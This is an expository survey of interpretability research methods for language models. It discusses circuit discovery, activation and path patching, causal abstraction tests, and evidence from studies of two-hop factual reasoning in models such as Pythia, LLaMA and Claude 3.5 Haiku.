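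Li and Subramani's results also give reason not to rely on reuse alone. Boolean logic had high reuse, yet removing its circuit did little more damage than removing random components. In OLMo-2-1B, whose training they followed from start to finish, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

Neurons gave the opposite result. The smallest of the neuron sets has 229,376 neurons, so each prompt's circuit contains about 22,900. At 3.9 percent reuse, only about 900 of these also belong to the task circuit. Studying one prompt at this level would therefore reveal thousands of neurons that matter for that prompt but not for most other prompts of the same task. Still, removing the few neurons that recurred usually harmed performance on their own task much more than removing another task's neurons did. The exception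 was the two-name task, where removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

Components can also be specific to one task, as with addition. Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in the circuit it was paired with. Accuracy fell by 95 percent on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the equivalent components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on their own task, or more.

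### Different methods, different circuits

The component circuits depended more on the discovery method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, addition and a science question, had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit found by one method therefore cannot be assumed to be the model's mechanism for that task.

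*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar case for the two-name task. One method found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour as well as other methods' circuits did but contained none of the heads known from earlier work. Several explanations can thus fit the same behaviour.

The settings used within one method also affect which circuit it finds. Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied how they combined and compared the effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, reporting the average overlap, and tentatively treating a circuit as stable only if that average is above 0.8.

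Some of this instability may come from circuits that never worked well. In the same Llama model, the circuits for the two-name task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. If two searches both fail to find a working circuit, the differences between their results are weak evidence of how the model does the task.

### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding different circuits on two prompts means that the model uses two mechanisms. It used a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must continue with the sixth word.

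They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they drew three separate samples of prompts. They then searched for a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked different, but mostly because each came from a different sample of prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366, so word frequency added little to the difference.

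But the circuits worked on each other's prompts. In every model, a circuit tested on a new sample from its own band kept about 99 to 102 percent of its accuracy. On other bands, circuits lost an average of only 1 to 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, a circuit made only of edges found in at least three of the five conditions matched the accuracy of a full circuit almost exactly.

Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt that supplied the stream at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

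Makou and colleagues ran a further test that is harder to interpret. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. These gains equal the entire difference in accuracy between the common edges alone and the full circuits. Yet the researchers also report that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added set may therefore have included edges that several bands share, which would make the similar gains less surprising.

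### Would the tests have noticed two mechanisms?

Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the models, removing most of the attention heads harmed only copying, while removing the MLPs in the same layers harmed only recall from the table.

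The circuits from these six models did not transfer to the other rule. Their accuracy was 99.9 percent on their own rule but 57.7 percent on the other, where they only had to rank the right answer above the one the wrong rule would give. The procedure can detect two mechanisms that are this distinct, but it could miss smaller differences, particularly between features inside a single component.

Pythia-1.4B was also an exception to the averages for word frequency. Its circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, but those found on common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. A researcher who tested only common words would therefore have a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits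 for common words. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, this asymmetry mostly reversed, although circuits again transferred well overall.

Word frequency also affected depth. Measured with the logit lens, the model's prediction settled 61 to 72 percent of the way through the layers for common words and 78 to 90 percent of the way through for rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap was about 29 percent of the layers, or seven of 24. Predictions for rare words also settled later when measured with the tuned lens. A prompt can therefore seem to need more depth just because its words are rare, even if the model is following the same rule as it does for common words.

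### Prompts that may need different mechanisms

Changing the structure of a sentence may have a deeper effect than changing its words. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the two-name task from a single forward pass. For each attention head involved, they looked for the earlier outputs that made the head attend where it did. They used 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

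In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of small groups according to the wording. So even for one simple task, the kind of variation that matters depends on the model.

Franco and colleagues also compared the information that reaches the same head in different prompts. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later name mover head uses this mark to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, Justin, comes first, so the same mark would lead to Daniel. For this prompt, the name mover relies on more general cues about words in parallel or repeated structures. Someone who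 studied only the first prompt might have concluded that the model picks the second name in a pair.

This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a lack of overlap alone, because it includes an account of what changes and why. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. Only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B had a description that passed their statistical test. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so part of each circuit is missing. Finally, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one name order works on the other, which is how Makou and colleagues found that different circuits could be interchangeable.

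The two studies can both be right, because replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the answer in the same place in the text, while reversing the names moves it. Testing whether a circuit found on one name order also works on the other would show whether GPT-2 small needs a different circuit for each. Wu and colleagues describe one failure of this kind of transfer between agreement prompts. They used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This single case shows that transfer can fail, but not that such failures are common.

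### When should a researcher study one prompt?

Sometimes the question is about one particular output. If a model gives a user a dangerous answer, engineers may need to know what produced it, and an average over a thousand other prompts could describe a different process. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a single user's prompt rather than one for a general capability. According to Franco and colleagues, its method combines results from several paraphrases of the prompt. The paraphrases are meant to help explain that one answer more reliably, not to estimate how often something happens.

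One prompt can also provide a counterexample. The claim that the last ten layers never affect arithmetic is false if skipping one of them changes the answer to a single sum. One solved problem can likewise set a lower bound on reasoning capacity. For claims like these, a researcher can search thousands of prompts for the most striking case, as long as nobody mistakes it for a typical one.

Close study of a few prompts is also often the best way to form a hypothesis. If GPT-2 small does use different signals for the two name orders, averaging over both would produce a description that fits neither. Franco and colleagues instead traced each prompt separately, grouped similar circuits and examined a representative from each group. The next step is to state what the hypothesis predicts and test it on a new random sample of prompts from each group. If the prediction holds on all 59 prompts in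 a sample, exceptions probably make up no more than about 5 percent of that group.

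## What evidence would show how a model computes an answer?

A hypothesis is testable on new prompts only if it predicts something specific. "Layer 12 matters for questions about countries" predicts little more than that removing layer 12 will make the model's answers to those questions worse. A claim about mechanism has to specify what information the model represents, where, and how later layers transform it.

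A 32-layer model might complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" with "Paris". One hypothesis is that the model represents France at the token "Tower" by layer 12, and later layers move this information to the last token and look up the capital. Researchers call France the bridge entity in this two-hop question because it connects the two facts needed for the answer.

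### What skipping a layer would reveal

Removing a layer can show that an answer depends on it, but not what the layer contributes. Suppose that skipping layer 10 makes the model answer "the" instead of "Paris". Layer 10 may help to identify the country, as hypothesized, or it may only recognize that "Eiffel" and "Tower" form one name. It may do processing that every prompt needs. It may also be part of a memorized direct link between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris", which appear together so often that a model could retrieve Paris without representing France.

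The wrong answer a model gives when a layer is skipped sometimes hints at how it computes the right one. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and skipping layer 20 changes the answer from "Paris" to "France", the model may have found the country and then failed to look up its capital. But "France" also often appears near "Eiffel Tower" in text, so a damaged model could produce it by association.

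If the model still answers "Paris" without the route through France, the direct link may again explain why. Suppose that route adds 6 to the logit of "Paris", the direct link adds 4, and no other token has a logit above 2. Removing it leaves "Paris" with a logit of 4, which is still the highest. An experimenter who checks only the top answer would conclude that the route through France is unnecessary, although it normally contributes 60 percent of the logit for "Paris".

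### Replacing France with Italy

Activation patching allows a more specific test. The experimenter asks the model the same question about an Italian landmark, stores the residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name after layer 12, and copies it to the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to "Rome". General damage could also change the answer, but it would be unlikely to change it to Italy's capital.

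If a prompt asks for the capital of the country where a landmark is, the Leaning Tower of Pisa is a better choice than the Colosseum because it is not in the capital. The Colosseum is in Rome, so a model that only associates landmarks with their own cities would also answer "Rome".

Even then, the copied vector might carry the identity of the landmark, the country or the finished answer. The word "capital" comes before the landmark in the prompt, so the model could already have answered the question by the landmark's last token. Two further tests help to separate these possibilities:

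- Copy the same vector into "The official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is".
- Average the stream over many Italian landmarks and over many French ones, then add the difference to the Eiffel Tower run. Most of what is particular to one landmark should cancel out.

| What the vector carries | Capital question | Language question | Capital question with the averaged difference |
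|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark | Rome | Italian | Paris |
| The country | Rome | Italian | Rome |
| The finished answer | Rome | not Italian | Rome |

We would expect "Rome", "Italian" and "Rome" only if the vector carries the country. A real vector may carry more than one of these things, so the results could be less clear.

None of these tests rules out a direct link that works alongside the country. In the example with logits, replacing France with Italy gives "Rome" 6 units from the country, while "Paris" keeps its 4 units from the direct link. The model answers "Rome" even though the direct link is still active. The experimenter could detect the link by checking whether "Paris" has a higher logit than in an ordinary run about the Leaning Tower.

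### Patching in both directions

Patching from the Leaning Tower run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original value is necessary for "Paris", and patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ when two components, A and B, both carry information about the country:

| How the model uses A and B | Leaning Tower value of A copied into the Eiffel Tower run | Eiffel Tower value of A copied into the Leaning Tower run |
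|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for "Paris" | "Paris" stays | "Paris" appears |
| "Paris" requires both | "Paris" disappears | "Paris" does not appear |

In the first row, A is sufficient but not necessary, and in the second it is necessary but not sufficient, so an experimenter who patches A in only one direction will miss its role in one row. Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of both properties.

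The two runs must also give different answers, because otherwise there is no answer for patching to restore. Curth and colleagues therefore limited their patching tests to family stories where changing one relationship changed the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was correct. Full patching also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate run for every token and layer, repeated for each relationship changed. A 100-token story with ten relationships would require 32,000 runs in a 32-layer model, which helps explain why such studies often use few examples.

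### Following the information from one component to another

Patching a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it. If the answer changes to "Rome", the experimenter still doesn't know which of these later components passed the information on. Path patching tests one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. For example, the sender could be an MLP in layer 8 at the landmark's last token, and the receiver could be an attention head in layer 15 that attends to this token from the end of the prompt.

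1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the Leaning Tower prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but change only the input to the receiver, replacing the sender's Eiffel Tower contribution with its Leaning Tower contribution. Keep all other components that come before the receiver at their stored values.
4. Let the components after the receiver react, and measure the answer.

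Because the residual stream is a sum, the changed input is simple to calculate:

new input = old input − sender's output for the Eiffel Tower + sender's output for the Leaning Tower

If this moves the answer towards "Rome", some of the information about the landmark or its country travels directly from the sender to the receiver. If patching the sender's output everywhere changes the answer but patching this path does not, the information reaches the answer by another route.

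Testing only a circuit's components can make a claim about its connections look much better than it is. Makou and colleagues tested their circuits both with only the connections that the search had selected and with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. The second test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, because the extra connections could perform computations missing from the proposed circuit.

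### Testing a whole hypothesis

An interchange intervention compares the network with a simple algorithm that the researcher has written down. For the Eiffel Tower question, the algorithm has two steps:

country = Country(landmark)

answer = Lookup(question, country)

The researcher then says which part of the network should hold the value of "country", for example the stream at the landmark's last token after layer 12. For each test, the researcher chooses a base prompt and a source prompt. In the algorithm, "country" takes its value from the source while everything else comes from the base, and this gives a predicted answer. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its answer matches:

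score = number of matching answers / number of pairs tested

With the Eiffel Tower's language question as the base and the Leaning Tower's capital question as the source, the prediction is "Italian".

Causal abstraction, a framework from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, is the theoretical basis for this procedure. An algorithm describes the network well to the extent that changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The test therefore checks a whole pattern of answers rather than one drop in accuracy.

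The score can be misleading if many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the model must name the capital of the country where a landmark is located, and the test uses ten landmarks, two from each of five countries. In ten of the 90 ordered pairs of different landmarks, both landmarks are in the same country. A part of the network that carries no relevant information would still match on those ten pairs, or 11 percent of the total. The other 80 pairs, where the answer should change, need a separate score.

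### What experiments on two-hop questions found

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing this prompt in two steps means identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then recalling his mother. The paper looked for each step separately.

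To test the first step, the researchers replaced "Superstition" with a song by another singer and used the logit lens to check whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more probable with the original song. At the best layer, it was more probable for 71 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

For the second step, they shifted the stream in the direction that most increased this probability, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened for 61 to 65 percent of prompts, where chance would again give 50 percent. The share did not increase with model size.

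In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together for up to 46 percent of prompts, against 25 percent by chance. This combined result adds little to the separate ones as evidence that the model links the two steps. The best separate success rates in that model were 71 and 64 percent, and two independent tests with those rates would both succeed about 45 percent of the time. Results also varied widely between types of question. Depending on the model and how the researchers changed the prompt, between 3 and 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence for both steps.

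In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to examine where the bridge entity and the answer appear. To reduce shortcuts, they removed questions that a model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the words "the performer of".

Patchscopes is a method that copies a vector from the residual stream into a different prompt, where the model generates a description of it. In one study, the new prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder for the vector. If the model then generates text about John Lennon, the vector contained information about him.

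The table gives the average layer where each entity first appeared, for questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" | Bridge entity at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
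| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity (John Lennon, for example) appeared at the end of the song's title before the answer appeared at the last token, which fits a two-step process. But in three of the models, the bridge entity appeared at the last token later, on average, than the answer did. If a model first copied "John Lennon" to the last token and then looked up his spouse there, the bridge entity should appear there before the answer. However, the averages cover different sets of questions because the method didn't always find both entities. It found the bridge entity at the end of the title in 46 to 75 percent of cases and the answer at the last token in 71 to 86 percent.

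Decoding an entity also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Biran and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the last token to the end of the title, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. This test or at least one of two decoding methods detected information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions. Because a decoding result alone was enough, this range doesn't show how often blocking attention changed the answer.

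They also studied questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. They proposed that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer store the fact it needs. To test this, they copied the stream from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

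But a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some corrections may have happened by chance, as could also happen in the searches for programs that skip or repeat layers. Back-patching also gives the model extra layers of computation. The result supports the idea that some failures come from timing, but it doesn't show how many. In 33 to 65 percent of the failures, Patchscopes had already found the right answer at the last token, so the model may have failed at a later stage there.

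### Ruling out a memorized answer

The filters in *Hopping Too Late* detect when a model answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", but not when it has memorized an association between the full wording and the answer. A stricter approach is to choose facts that the model is unlikely to have read together.

Yang and colleagues took this approach for SOCRATES, the shortcut-free dataset described earlier. They searched about 4.8 billion documents for any that contained both a question's starting point and its answer. In an older dataset, they found that all 468 questions about the capital of a person's country failed a similar test. The Eiffel Tower question would fail it too.

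On the remaining questions, when the models could recall both facts and the bridge entity was a country, GPT-4o gave the right answer without written steps in 84.5 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82.6 percent. The rates were 5.7 and 6.7 percent when the bridge entity was a year. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions used a country, and those were mostly about national anthems and country codes, so the high scores come from a small and rather narrow set.

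The researchers could check OLMo 7B's training data directly because it is public, but they could only estimate what closed models' training data contained. Of the 110 suitable questions for which OLMo 7B could recall both facts at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at least once. For 12 of those 13, it learned the separate facts before it could combine them, and the starting point and the answer never appeared together in its training data.

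This is good evidence against a memorized link, and the method also works on models whose internals are private. But it doesn't show where a model represents the bridge entity or how the model uses it. Finding that out requires interventions, ideally on the same questions.

### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, produces a two-hop answer. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

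Researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features to imitate the original model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. This produced an attribution graph, which they simplified by removing weak connections and grouping related features by hand.

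The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. The researchers checked this path by changing the corresponding features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

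The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a two-step route and a shortcut for the same answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same combination in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. Since a model may both reason in two steps and use a memorized link, researchers should measure how much each route contributes.

The evidence for the Texas step is strong because the swap produced a specific answer that the hypothesis predicted. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them. But the method has substantial limits:

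- It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are selected successes.
- The graph describes the replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. Some of the computation ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret.
- The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas".
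- Some agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed by the way the interventions work. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### How patching can create a mechanism

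An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose the residual stream at one position has two coordinates, (u, v), and is (1, 0) for French landmarks and (−1, 0) for Italian ones. Later layers use only v. A negative v moves the answer towards "Rome", but v is zero in every ordinary run.

Copying the whole Italian vector changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The answer stays the same, which correctly shows that the model does not use the country information at this position. But now suppose the experimenter patches only the part of the vector along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2:

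new vector = (1, 0) + [d · (−1, 0) − d · (1, 0)] · d = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The patch changed v from 0 to −1, so the model answers "Rome". The direction combines a coordinate that carries the country but doesn't affect the answer with one that affects the answer but normally carries no information. The direction as a whole seems to carry the country because the first coordinate distinguishes French from Italian landmarks and changing the second changes the answer.

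The experimenter could reveal the problem here by copying the whole vector, which has no effect, or by comparing the patched values with those in ordinary runs, where v is never −1. Copying a whole vector can also mislead, because it can put information about Italy at one token while other tokens still carry information about the Eiffel Tower.

Strong interventions can also produce an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. When they replaced the Texas features with features for something other than a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The weaker the intervention needed to produce the predicted answer, the better the evidence that the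 model normally uses that route.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

If every interchange test uses questions about capitals, the results cannot distinguish "this position represents France" from "this position represents Paris." Each country in the test has exactly one capital, so both explanations predict the same answer for every swap, and both could score 100 percent. Testing more landmarks would not help, but adding a few questions about languages would, because the two explanations then make different predictions. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, which means that the data fit several explanations equally well.

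The problem can also arise with well-chosen questions. According to Makou and colleagues, another study by Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for some toy models. It found that several circuits with different structures could all pass the current tests, as could different interpretations of what the parts compute and different ways of matching an algorithm to the network. Nobody can list all the alternatives for a large language model, so passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

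The method of analysis can also influence the kind of explanation researchers find. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give the example of addition. Some researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those in trigonometry, while attribution graphs for the same task show features that work like entries in a lookup table. The replacement model used to build these graphs is trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so it may split one continuous structure into many separate features.

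Researchers can still choose between explanations by finding an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. If no available test separates them, researchers should claim only what the explanations have in common. For example, if swaps work equally well after each of layers 10 to 16, the evidence supports "the model represents the country somewhere in this range" better than "layer 12 finds the country".

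### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists the minimum evidence that would reasonably support each kind of claim about a model, along with a prediction the researcher should write down before the final test.

| Claim | Least evidence | Prediction made in advance |
|---|---|---|
| This answer survives skipping this layer | One prompt and one removal | None needed |
| The model does not need this layer for questions of this kind | A random sample of prompts with varied facts and wording, and at least two replacement values | New prompts of this kind will survive too |
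| This layer contributes nothing to these answers | All of the above, plus joint removals with likely backups and a measurement of its effect in the undisturbed model | Removing the backups will not make the layer matter |
| This layer does something specific to this task | Removals on several tasks, with matched random controls and removal of parts important to other tasks | Removing the layer will harm this task much more than the others |
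| This position represents the country | Swaps in both directions for many landmarks and more than one type of question, with other positions as controls | The answer will change to "Rome" or "Italian", depending on the question |
| The model finds the country and then looks up its capital | All the evidence for the previous claim, plus path patching and questions where a memorized link is unlikely | Changing only the path that carries the country will change the capital |
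| The model uses more depth on harder problems | Tasks of graded difficulty with similar wording and one-token answers, scored separately for solved and failed problems | Longer chains will involve more layers, whether the extra layers are early or late |
| The model can perform at most k dependent steps in one pass | Graded tasks that go beyond k steps and exclude shortcuts, with varied prompts and attempts to train the skill | Accuracy will fall to the level of guessing beyond k steps, even after training |
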